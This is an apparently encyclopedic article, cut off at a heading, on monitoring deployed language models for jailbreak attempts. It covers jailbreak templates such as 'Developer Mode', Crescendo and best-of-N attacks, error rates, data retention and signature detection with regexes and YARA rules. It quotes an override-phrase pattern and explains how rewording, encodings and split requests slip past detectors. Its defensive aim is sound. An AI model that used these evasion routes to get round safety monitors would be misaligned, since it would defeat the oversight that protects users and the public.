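# Monitoring deployed language models for jailbreak attempts, and the role of signature-based detection

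## What a jailbreak attempt is and what a monitor has to decide

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write text their developers don't want them to, such as malware, phishing emails or instructions for making a chemical weapon. As safeguards, developers train the models to refuse certain requests, and many also run separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards exist to prevent. A jailbreak attempt is a prompt or conversation meant to do this, whether or not it succeeds. Organisations that run models look for such attempts in production traffic, meaning real users' requests and the model's replies.

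Monitors have two main tools, signatures and classifiers. A signature is a stored pattern of a known attack, which a program matches against new text. A classifier is a trained model that scores how likely a prompt, a reply or a whole exchange is to be harmful or to be a jailbreak. Harmful text and jailbreak text are different things, so a detector for one will often flag different text from a detector for the other.

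### Template and payload

Many jailbreaks have two parts. The template is the reusable text that defeats the safeguard, and the payload is the harmful request that the user inserts into it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of ten months of chatbot prompts, represents a malicious prompt as a template joined to a payload. The order can vary, and some methods put text both before and after the request, as *Attention Slipping* (2025) describes. Piet and colleagues also note that some templates have no payload and just press the model to comply with whatever the user asks.

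The "Developer Mode" prompt of 2023 is a typical case. On 9 June 2023 it was the top prompt on JailbreakChat, a website where users uploaded jailbreaks and voted on them. The prompt tells ChatGPT to disregard its earlier instructions and act as a version of itself with a special mode switched on. Since the model could not have known about such a mode, the prompt supplies a history for it, involving internal tests in 2022, and then requires every answer to come from that mode. It ends by asking the model to show its understanding by answering a first question, which is left blank. The user only has to fill in the blank with a payload. Many people can therefore send nearly identical text with quite different requests at the end, and signatures work best on this kind of repeated text.

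Not every jailbreak divides into a template and a payload. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader definition. The attacker takes a harmful prompt $P_{harm}$ that the model would normally refuse, applies a transformation $T$, and sends the result, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$. The jailbreak succeeds if a judge finds that the model's reply fulfils the intent of $P_{harm}$. The judge ignores $P_j$ because the transformation may have obscured that intent. Inserting a payload into a template is one such transformation, and so is putting the request into a cipher or a rare language. A jailbreak can also stretch over a conversation. In Crescendo, a technique named by Microsoft and summarised in Kumari's newspaper article *Explained*, the user steers the model towards restricted content through a series of questions that each seem harmless. There may be no single message that a monitor could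 sensibly call the template.

### Attempt and success, narrow and universal

Xu and colleagues judge a jailbreak's success by the model's reply. Everyday usage is looser. Kumari calls a jailbreak an attempt to make a model ignore its rules, but soon afterwards cites Microsoft's definition, a technique that causes the safeguards to fail. A failed attempt counts as a jailbreak only under the first definition.

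A count of attempts can greatly overstate the number of breaches. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, collected the entries to two public contests in prompt injection, a related kind of attack, and found that only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their aim. Contestants submit far more experiments than ordinary users do, so this figure is a poor guide to the success rate in production traffic. A monitor that reads only prompts cannot tell which attempts succeeded. Even a confirmed failure does not rule out a later breach, since a prompt that fails once can work when the user modifies or repeats it.

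Whether the attempt or its success matters depends on the monitor's job. Piet and colleagues require their blocking detector to stop every successful jailbreak, but it may block or allow failed ones. Their second system, which searches for new kinds of attack, examines only prompts that drew a harmful reply. Some models also have a guardrail, a separate check on the prompt or the reply. For these, *SoK* (2025), a survey of such guardrails, counts an attack as successful only if it gets past the check and the model still produces harmful content. People also dispute whether particular cases count as jailbreaks. When a hacker announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch in June 2026, the developer, Anthropic, said it was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

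Successful jailbreaks differ in breadth. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, rather than a single toxic reply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds minor jailbreaks, a class below narrow ones, which only work on requests that the safeguards block as a precaution and that are very unlikely to do harm.

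The non-profit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biological or cyber threats (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). By that standard, its testers found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

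Breadth matters to a monitor because a universal jailbreak is worth sharing and will probably reappear, whereas a narrow one may turn up only once. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks in circulation so far have been universal, although they found only 938 universal jailbreaks, with or without a payload, among 2,674 prompts that an earlier collection, JailbreakHub, had labelled as jailbreaks. Most of the rest were long role-play stories written to draw explicit content from a model, and some were harmless. Anyone who trains or tests a detector on such a collection without checking it inherits any labelling errors.

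### Prompt injection

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. In a prompt injection, an attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or its user, because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. The text may be in a web page or an email that the model reads for someone else. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to obtain content that the model's safety training forbids, and a prompt injection by how it works.

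Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, but either can occur alone. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks the shop's rules and no others. If someone gets a bare model, with no application around it, to produce forbidden content, that is only a jailbreak, since there were no instructions to override. An attack is both when the injected text also contains a jailbreak. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats these as successive steps, in which the injection gets the attacker's text into the model's input and the jailbreak then widens what the model will do.

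### Why testing before release is not enough

Developers can't replace monitoring with testing before release, because there are too many possible prompts to check them all. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) allows about $10^{250}$ different texts of 50 tokens. Testers must sample, and they mostly try prompts similar to attacks they already know. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each model, all of them combinations of some 60 publicly documented techniques, and calls the resulting standard a floor. The two models with no universal jailbreak in that test may still be vulnerable to other methods.

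Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that outside and internal teams attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release without finding a universal jailbreak, but that someone will probably find one eventually. For this reason, Anthropic combines the safeguards with monitoring and keeps customer data for 30 days. Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model over a bypass that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic considered the bypass minor but trained a new classifier to block it. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

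It made sense to put the fix in a classifier because retraining a leading model is slow and expensive. Piet and colleagues observe that the safety training of deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months or more. Developers can update a separate detector much faster, without changing the model it protects.

### Signatures and anomalies in computer security

Piet and colleagues compare jailbreak detectors with antivirus software, which is where the idea of a signature comes from. An antivirus vendor analyses a malicious program, extracts a pattern that identifies it and sends the pattern to customers, whose scanners search their files for it. Network intrusion detection systems apply the same method to traffic, comparing packets with a database of patterns from known attacks. Both kinds of system pass anything that matches no pattern as normal, so customers are exposed between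 the day an attack appears and the day its signature reaches them.

An anomaly detector instead learns a profile of normal activity and raises an alarm at anything that departs from it. It can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless requests that are unusual, and users of a general-purpose chatbot make many of these. Most jailbreak classifiers fall between signature-based and anomaly detection. They learn from labelled examples of attacks, as signature writers do, but can also flag text that resembles those examples without repeating them.

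### Counting errors

Whatever the method, a detector that either flags a message or lets it pass can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| | The message is an attack | The message is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Detector lets it pass | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN). Its complement, the share it misses, is the false negative rate.
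- The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that it flags, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real attacks, TP / (TP + FP).
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that consists of attacks, (TP + FN) divided by the sum of all four counts.

When attacks become rarer, recall and the false positive rate stay the same because each uses a single column of the table, but precision falls because it uses both. A detector with few false positives per thousand harmless messages can therefore still produce mostly false alarms. Test sets hide this problem because they contain a larger share of jailbreaks than ordinary traffic does. About one in six prompts in the full JailbreaksOverTime dataset is a jailbreak, but in the part that came from an ordinary public chatbot, JailbreaksOverTime found only 54 among some 19,700 prompts.

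### Harmful content or jailbreak text

To use the table's columns, someone must first decide what counts as an attack. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) sorts prompts along two axes, how harmful the request is and whether the user has disguised it. A direct question about how to build a bomb is harmful but contains no jailbreak. A harmless request can also be disguised. In an example from *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), a user wants advice on protecting creative work from piracy but puts the question inside a film script, with assurances that everything is fictional. A detector of harmful content should flag only the bomb question, while a detector of jailbreak text should flag only the piracy question.

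Two products on the market that specialise in detecting attack patterns recognise many known jailbreaks but miss most harmful requests that are stated plainly. Mariaccia and colleagues tested both on plain harmful requests in eleven categories. LLM Guard caught none in nine categories and 3.3% in the other two, and Prompt Guard caught no more than 20% in any category. The researchers also asked GPT-4, a general-purpose model, whether each prompt was harmful, and it caught at least 70% in ten of the eleven categories.

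Harmless questions in jailbreak templates produce the opposite error, false positives. Mariaccia and colleagues considered these prompts ambiguous and left them out of their score. The successor benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), labels them harmless. Under that rule, the dedicated jailbreak detectors had a median false positive rate of 50.4%, compared with 14.2% for general models that judged harm. One of these detectors, Lakera Guard, had the highest recall of all, 95.3%, but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts.

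Whether that is a bad result depends on what the operator does with a flag. It is hard to defend if a flag blocks the user, but if the text goes to an analyst who collects new templates, many of these "false" positives are useful, since a template that works with a harmless question may later be used with a harmful one. The exact percentages should also be treated with some caution, because one of the four test sets wraps a single harmless sentence in hundreds of ways, and none of the four is live traffic. The ranking reversed on prompt injection, where the dedicated detector PIGuard reached 92.1% recall with 0.3% false positives and no general model exceeded 69.2% recall, perhaps because those models were asked about harm and never about injection.

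An operator is therefore better off recording separately whether the request is harmful, whether the text contains a jailbreak or an injection, and whether the model complied. Whether the request is harmful is often the hardest to judge. A shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to watch for uses the same words as a thief, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that detectors which rely on wording frequently flag such questions. In computer security, even a careful reader may be unable to tell. Anthropic points out that professional testers and criminals both write exploits and break into systems, and that they differ in who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. A prompt seldom shows who is asking or who authorised the work.

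## Where monitoring takes place, from a single request to an account's history

The rest of the conversation or the account's earlier requests may give a strong hint of who is asking and why, so operators check traffic at several points. Later checks can draw on more text but can prevent less harm.

| Stage | What the monitor can read | What the operator can still prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
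| Inline check of the input | The prompt, often with the conversation before it | The whole reply | Delay before the first word |
| Check during generation | The model's internal activations | The rest of the reply | Little delay, but retraining for each new model |
| Inline check of the reply | The reply so far | Whatever the user has not yet received | Repeated checks, or slower text |
| Offline monitoring | The finished exchange | Later requests | Storage, and computing time for larger models |
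| Aggregation | Many conversations or accounts | Later requests, and reuse of the same jailbreak | Longer storage and less privacy |

### One request, step by step

A shop's chatbot might use a model developed by another company. When a user types a question, the shop's software adds the conversation so far and the shop's own instructions, then sends everything to the developer through an API, the interface that lets the shop's software use the model. The developer usually logs the exchange. OpenAI's logs for abuse monitoring can hold prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs, according to its API documentation. Logging does not itself block a jailbreak attempt, but the checks that run after the exchange depend on the logs.

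Only an inline check of the input lets the operator refuse before the model has produced anything. The user has to wait for the result, unless the model starts its reply in parallel and the operator holds the text back until the check finishes. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, compares the speed of the main methods. Pattern-matching rules are typically faster than AI-based tools. Of the AI-based tools, probes add very little delay, trained classifiers add more, and a general-purpose model instructed to assess the text often adds the most. A smaller general-purpose model costs less but may be less accurate.

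Operators can also use a lightweight check to select traffic for one that needs more compute. The security company NeuralTrust says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has such a pair: a fast classifier looks for biology and cybersecurity topics in every conversation, and a slower reasoning model examines what it finds. Suppose the slow check uses 50 times as much compute as the fast one and receives 2% of the traffic. The pair then uses twice as much compute as the fast check alone, and one twenty-fifth as much as running the slow check on everything. This arrangement loses some recall because the slow model never receives attacks that the fast classifier misses.

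While the model writes its reply, a probe can read its activations. OpenAI added such classifiers to two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, where they can stop an unsafe answer during generation. According to NeuralTrust, the system pauses the stream of text while a separate check decides whether to block or resume. A false alarm from the probe may therefore cause only a short delay for the user.

Checking the model's reply can catch requests that got past the input check, because a disguised prompt may still draw a plainly harmful answer. The operator must either hold text until it passes the check, which slows the reply, or release it at once, which lets the user see some harmful text before the check flags it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes real-time classifiers on both inputs and outputs, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological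 and nuclear weapons.

An exchange can continue after a request is flagged. When Claude Fable 5 blocks a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead, and the system tells the user about the switch. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5% of sessions. OpenAI similarly lets users retry a blocked GPT-5.6 prompt on a less capable model. Such fallbacks make false positives less disruptive, so developers can set stricter thresholds. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledges that the new safeguards can inconvenience harmless users. It is unclear from the tenfold figure alone how much of the increase came from better detection and how much from greater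 caution.

The model's own refusals are another layer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests with cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers would still have to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra didn't refuse.

Inline checks need more compute when a model works as an agent, running programs and using other tools for long periods. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using traffic for unauthorised actions, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says has a "significant compute cost". These monitors check for misbehaviour by the model rather than the user, but like jailbreak monitors, they can interrupt legitimate work. If one of OpenAI's monitors pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but over the API the task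 stops.

### Offline monitoring

Once an exchange has ended, nobody is waiting for a reply, so the operator can run a larger model over the full text. Anthropic says this is why offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones. The company uses offline classifiers to identify jailbreaks and jailbreak attempts, and they could also help it measure how often people discover new jailbreaks.

Offline monitoring can't undo a harmful reply, so its value depends on whether the user needs several replies. Anthropic expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to build one of these weapons, which would leave time to notice the misuse and cut off access. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a useful plan in a short session and carry it out without the model. In that case, offline monitoring would come too late, and only refusals and inline checks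 could help.

Developing a universal jailbreak also takes many attempts, which show up in the logs. Anthropic held a public contest against an earlier version of its classifiers, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four obtained answers to all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each. The sixth question alone took at least 40 rounds of feedback. A monitor that reviewed stored traffic every day would have had several chances to detect such a person. However, contestants had no reason to hide, and someone who copies a finished jailbreak leaves far fewer attempts in the logs.

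The recall of an offline monitor is hard to measure because nobody knows how many attacks it missed. Anthropic planned to measure it using its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks. Since these participants are known attackers, Anthropic can check how many of them its monitors flag.

### Misuse that shows only across messages or accounts

A monitor has to read the whole conversation to detect a gradual escalation such as Crescendo, and this gets expensive. A conversation of 40 turns with 500 tokens each contains 20,000 tokens. A monitor that starts again from the beginning at every turn processes 410,000 tokens, about twenty times as many, unless it can reuse earlier computation. Operators can save money by rereading the conversation only when a cheaper check flags it. Probes avoid most of the extra cost because the monitored model has already processed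 the earlier turns.

A user can also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts and spread them over separate conversations or accounts. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a weakness of general-purpose models used as judges, but it affects any detector that reads one exchange at a time. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together look like an attempted cyberattack. Better accuracy on single messages does little against this, since each message may in fact be harmless on its own.

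Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. The variation that works may be unremarkable, but hundreds of near-copies from one account are easy to notice, even with a simple text comparison.

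Misuse can also come from people who have taken over business customers' credentials, as Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports. Each of a thief's requests can look ordinary on its own (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, 2026), so the operator has to compare them with the account's usual behaviour. Anomaly detection is more likely to work here than across a whole chatbot service, because one company's past traffic defines normal use much more narrowly.

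Comparing accounts can reveal coordination and shared templates. A strange prompt from one user is weak evidence, but the same text from fifty unconnected accounts in a week suggests that a jailbreak is circulating. The operator can turn that text into a signature and search any traffic it has kept for earlier uses.

### Adding up flags by account

The simplest way to use an account's history is to count its flags. Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a user sends 200 harmless prompts. The expected number of false flags is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. If flags are independent, the chance of three or more is

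$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{200}{k}\, 0.001^{k}\, 0.999^{200-k} \approx 0.0011.$$

About 18% of such users would receive at least one flag, but only 0.11% would receive three. A threshold of three therefore seems to exclude nearly all harmless users. It can also make a weak detector useful. If the detector flags only 30% of jailbreak attempts, an attacker who makes 20 attempts still has a 96% chance of reaching three flags, again assuming the flags are independent.

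Flags are not independent, however, because each user's prompts resemble one another. A security researcher regularly asks about exploits and malware, and a detector that mistakes one such question for an attack will probably misclassify the next. If the false positive rate on the researcher's prompts is 2%, the researcher can expect four flags over 200 prompts, and the chance of three or more rises to 76%.

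A detector's average false positive rate can hide large differences between users. Suppose 10,000 harmless users each send 200 prompts, and 1% of them are security researchers with a false positive rate of 2%. If everyone else has a rate of about 0.08%, the overall rate is still 0.1%. If every user had that overall rate and flags were independent, about 11 users would reach a threshold of three flags. With the different rates, about 82 would reach it, and 76 of them would be researchers.

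Because a detector tends to make the same error on similar messages, someone who sends twenty variations of a template it doesn't recognise may receive no flags, even if its average recall is high. When the detector rescores a conversation at every turn, a single suspicious passage can trigger a new flag each time and inflate the count. Counting flagged conversations instead of flagged messages avoids this, but a researcher who has many conversations about exploits may still accumulate many flags.

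The researcher benefits from information about who they are. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists conversation monitoring, enforcement against particular users and trust-based access as separate safeguards. Anthropic exempts some organisations from its real-time blocks on output after checking their legitimacy and security practices. These exemptions make the organisations' credentials attractive to thieves, so Anthropic monitors how trusted customers use the models and pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys.

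An account's history can also change how the system treats its next request. When OpenAI rates an account as higher-risk, it makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests and gives its monitors more context to read. This should help with split tasks and slow escalation. But a mistaken rating affects everything the person does afterwards, and the mistake can reinforce itself if operators use refusals as evidence of risk. Human review and account bans, which come later, depend on the same ratings.

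### What developers, their customers and guardrail suppliers can see

A model's developer has the widest view of how people use its model. It can read activations and the model's written reasoning, compare traffic from all its customers, block replies, retrain the model and close accounts. But it often can't tell who is asking, because a company may send the prompts of thousands of users through one API key. The number of flags on such a key is not a reliable sign of misuse. If 1,000 harmless users each send 200 prompts through one key, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 200 flags.

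A company that builds on a model developer's API can tell its users apart and knows what its application is for. It can screen text before and after the model call and suspend individual users. It can't read the activations of a closed model, and it can learn only from its own traffic. Forrester warns that such companies depend on safeguards they don't operate, because the developer decides how sensitive those safeguards are. A company that runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can use every type of detector, including probes, but has no developer also monitoring its traffic.

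A third-party guardrail supplier, such as the maker of Lakera Guard, checks text that its customers send. It may notice the same jailbreak template at several companies that use different developers' models, which no single developer could do. But it cannot access a closed model's activations, and it knows an account's history only if the customer supplies it. It also depends on the customer's software to act on its verdict.

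Google and Microsoft each have more than one of these roles. Google publishes ShieldGemma, a family of classifiers with 2 to 27 billion parameters that other companies can run, and hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its Azure service. According to the Frontier Model Forum, authorised Microsoft employees assess content flagged on Azure when the automated classifier's confidence is too low or the context is complex. The cloud company may also hold the stored text. When a customer uses one of Anthropic's most capable models through Google's or Amazon's cloud, Anthropic leaves the retained data in that company's environment.

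### Retention periods and privacy

Checks across conversations generally need stored text, but many businesses had signed contracts under which the developer would store none. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, or longer if needed to comply with the law or prevent harm. Approved customers can choose Modified Abuse Monitoring, which leaves their content out of these logs, or Zero Data Retention, which also stops some API features from storing responses. Customers who choose either option are responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. Automated checks still cover zero-retention traffic, but OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that these checks judged each interaction alone.

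Anthropic responded to this limitation by requiring retention for its most capable models. From 9 June 2026 it kept prompts and replies for 30 days on every platform that offered Claude Fable 5 or its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, overriding existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the default to later versions, up to Fable 5.2 of November 2026, and describes 30 days as a minimum.

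By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in certain circumstances, such as after an automated system has flagged it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Flagged text can also be kept past the 30-day deletion date, for up to two years according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. A false positive can therefore reduce a user's privacy even when it blocks nothing, because a harmless conversation may be stored longer and a reviewer may read it.

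Many regulated businesses could not accept these terms. Banks, hospitals and law firms work under rules about who may see their records, and they would have had to notify clients and rewrite contracts before letting a new company hold the data. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the policy led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

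There is a strong case for storing text for some period, since nobody can correlate messages that no longer exist, but the case for 30 days in particular is weaker. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argues for "a meaningful period of time" without showing why that period should be 30 days. Anthropic's 2025 threat model describes misuse that lasts weeks or months, and a 30-day window would cover only part of a project that lasts months.

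Both companies have since moved towards storage that the customer controls. OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing in August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September. In both systems, software looks for patterns across related interactions. OpenAI also planned a version that keeps the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert.

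Anthropic began rolling out an early version of its system in late November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers still have to keep the text for 30 days, but in their own cloud accounts and under their own encryption keys. The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans. If the software finds a possible problem, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer's alert includes details of the conversation.

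During the transition, Anthropic allowed eligible customers to use the Fable models with zero retention. Its real-time classifiers still covered that traffic, but without stored text Anthropic could not correlate requests over time, which it had considered necessary in June. Anthropic can withdraw this permission in response to misuse.

Neither system hides the text from software. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a program has to decrypt a conversation to scan it. A promise that employees can't read a conversation is therefore weaker than a promise that the company's systems can't. OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from the company even while its technology processes them.

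OpenAI's guarantees have exceptions too. Even for zero-retention customers, it keeps images for manual review if its systems flag them as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also give a customer written notice that it is withdrawing zero retention for a particular model, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under one form of withdrawal, called Safety Retention, OpenAI staff may read the content that classifiers flag. Consumer ChatGPT plans never had zero retention, and the new system doesn't cover them.

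When the customer holds the stored text, the customer also has to provide the people who review alerts. These reviewers are better placed than the developer's staff to know whether an employee was authorised to test an exploit. The arrangement works less well if the customer itself is misusing the model. It may also slow the discovery of new jailbreaks, because a developer that receives only a label cannot write a signature unless the customer shares the text.

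## How signature-based detection works

To write a signature, an analyst starts with the text of a known attack and decides how much of it a new message must repeat to count as a match. A signature that requires an exact copy will almost never flag a harmless message, but it misses the attack if even one character changes. Looser signatures catch more variants but also flag more harmless messages. The table lists six kinds of signature, from the most literal to the most general, all of which take the text of a message as input.

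| Kind | What the monitor stores | Matching operation | Output | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | A fingerprint of a whole text | Compute the message's fingerprint and look it up | Match or no match | Far below 1 ms |
| String | A phrase | Search the message for the phrase | Match and its position | Below 1 ms for a short prompt |
| Regular expression | A pattern that covers many phrases | Search for any text that fits the pattern | Matching words and their position | About 1 ms |
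| YARA rule | Several patterns and a condition | Search for each pattern, then evaluate the condition | Name of the rule | About the same, rising with text length |
| Near-duplicate matching | The short word sequences in a text | Measure how many the message shares | Score from 0 to 1 | Rises with the number of stored texts |
| Embedding lookup | A list of numbers that represents a text's meaning | Compute such a list for the message and find the nearest stored ones | Nearest stored texts and their similarity | About 50 ms |

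The figures of 1 and 50 milliseconds come from Nova Hunting's *Nova-tracer Skill*, the documentation for an open-source prompt scanner. The other figures are rough comparisons.

### Hashes, strings and regular expressions

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length. Identical texts have identical fingerprints, and two different texts practically never share one. Looking up a fingerprint takes about as long in a table of a million known attacks as in a table of a thousand. But a hash of the whole message is useless against most templates, because the payload changes each time. For example, each new question inserted into the "Developer Mode" prompt produces a different fingerprint. Hashing each paragraph separately can still detect the template, as long as users leave some of its paragraphs unchanged.

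String search looks for a characteristic phrase anywhere in the message, so a match doesn't depend on the payload. Algorithms such as Aho–Corasick can look for thousands of phrases in one pass, in time that depends mainly on the length of the message. The hard part is choosing a phrase that attackers copy but other people seldom write.

A regular expression describes many phrases at once. For example, the pattern `(ignore|forget|disregard) (previous|prior|earlier|above) (instructions|rules)` covers 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 phrases, but it misses any synonym the analyst didn't list. A keyword-proximity rule is looser still, since it only requires certain words to occur near each other.

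*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) proposes using both regular expressions and proximity rules to protect chatbots that look up documents before they answer. Each match has a confidence score, which determines whether the system lets the message through with a flag, replaces the matching words with a neutral placeholder, or blocks the message.

### A YARA rule worked by hand

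A single phrase is often not enough evidence of a jailbreak attempt, because people also quote jailbreaks to ask about them. YARA rules address this by combining several patterns in one condition. Malware analysts have long used these rules to identify and classify malicious files. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how Cisco also uses them against attacks on language models, and they consider the format well suited to detecting attacks built on templates.

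The rule below looks for three invented phrases that stand in for the wording of a real template.

```
rule Lantern_Template
{
    strings:
        $a = "blue lantern mode" nocase
        $b = "lantern rules apply" nocase
        $c = "signed, the lantern" nocase

    condition:
        2 of them and filesize > 100
}
```

The word `nocase` makes a pattern ignore the difference between capital and small letters. The condition requires at least two of the three phrases and a text of more than 100 bytes, which is the same as 100 characters in plain English text. Suppose two users send these messages:

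> Blue Lantern mode is now on. Until I say stop, lantern rules apply to every reply. First question: how do tides work?

> What does blue lantern mode mean? I saw it in a forum post about chatbots, and nobody there explained it.

| Test | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| `$a` | Present | Present |
| `$b` | Present | Absent |
| `$c` | Absent | Absent |
| At least two phrases | Yes (2) | No (1) |
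| More than 100 bytes | Yes (117) | Yes (105) |
| Result | Match | No match |

The first message matches even though its payload is a harmless question about tides, because the rule describes only the template. The condition `any of them` would also flag the second message, while `all of them` would miss the first. The length requirement excludes short questions that mention two of the phrases, such as "Does blue lantern mode mean lantern rules apply?", which has 48 characters. The rule would still match a message from a teacher who pastes in the whole template and asks how it works.

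According to YARA's manual, conditions can also count how often a phrase occurs or require it to appear in a certain part of the text. An analyst could, for instance, look for a template's opening words only in the first 200 bytes. The length test needs care in other languages. Most Chinese characters take three bytes in UTF-8, so 40 of them would exceed the 100-byte limit. YARA's text patterns are also meant only for unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation, so to match a phrase in Russian or Chinese, the analyst can write out its bytes as hexadecimal numbers.

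According to the security company Gen Digital, YARA searches for the strings first and evaluates the condition last. The length test therefore makes the rule more precise but doesn't reduce the work of searching. That work is manageable even at a very large scale. VirusTotal, which runs a malware-scanning service, reports in *yara-x 1.19.0* that it has checked billions of files against tens of thousands of rules using YARA-X, the successor to the original program. The original has been in maintenance mode, with no major new features, since YARA-X 1.0 came out in June 2025, according to *YARA-X is stable!* (Alvarez, 2025).

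### Normalising text before matching

The example rule would miss "blue lantern mode" if a user typed two spaces between the words. Many monitors therefore normalise a message first, meaning that they convert it to a standard form, so that analysts don't need a pattern for every way of writing the same phrase. *A Layered Security Framework* standardises Unicode characters, collapses repeated spaces and decodes two common encodings. With the addition of letter case, the steps look like this:

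| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decode Base64 | `Ymx1ZSBsYW50ZXJuIG1vZGU=` | `blue lantern mode` |
| Decode URL encoding | `blue%20lantern%20mode` | `blue lantern mode` |
| Standardise Unicode variants | `ｂｌｕｅ lantern mode` | `blue lantern mode` |
| Collapse whitespace | `blue   lantern   mode` | `blue lantern mode` |
| Convert to small letters | `Blue LANTERN Mode` | `blue lantern mode` |

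A signature-based detector has to decode Base64 passages before it converts a message to lowercase. Base64 treats capital and lowercase letters as different symbols, so lowercasing the message first would make those passages unreadable.

YARA can also search for a phrase in Base64 without decoding the message. Base64 encodes three bytes at a time, and a phrase can start at any of the three positions in a group, so YARA generates three encoded versions and looks for each. It can't combine this search with `nocase`, so an analyst who wants to find both "Blue lantern mode" and "blue lantern mode" in Base64 has to write two patterns.

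Normalisation only undoes changes that somebody anticipated. A capable language model can read misspelled words, simple ciphers and dozens of languages, and no list of decoding steps covers everything the model understands. Standard Unicode normalisation converts the wide letters in the table but doesn't convert a Cyrillic "а" to the identical-looking Latin letter, so the monitor needs a separate table of lookalikes. Users can also encode text repeatedly, and the monitor has to limit how many layers it decodes. None of these steps helps if the attacker rewords the prompt.

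Too much normalisation causes errors. If the monitor converts digits to the letters they resemble, it may find words in product codes. Normalisation also removes evidence, because a request that arrives in Base64 for no obvious reason is suspicious whatever it contains. Monitors can keep this evidence by matching against both the original and the normalised text. Nova Hunting's scanner has a separate group of rules for encoded and disguised text.

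### Near-duplicate matching

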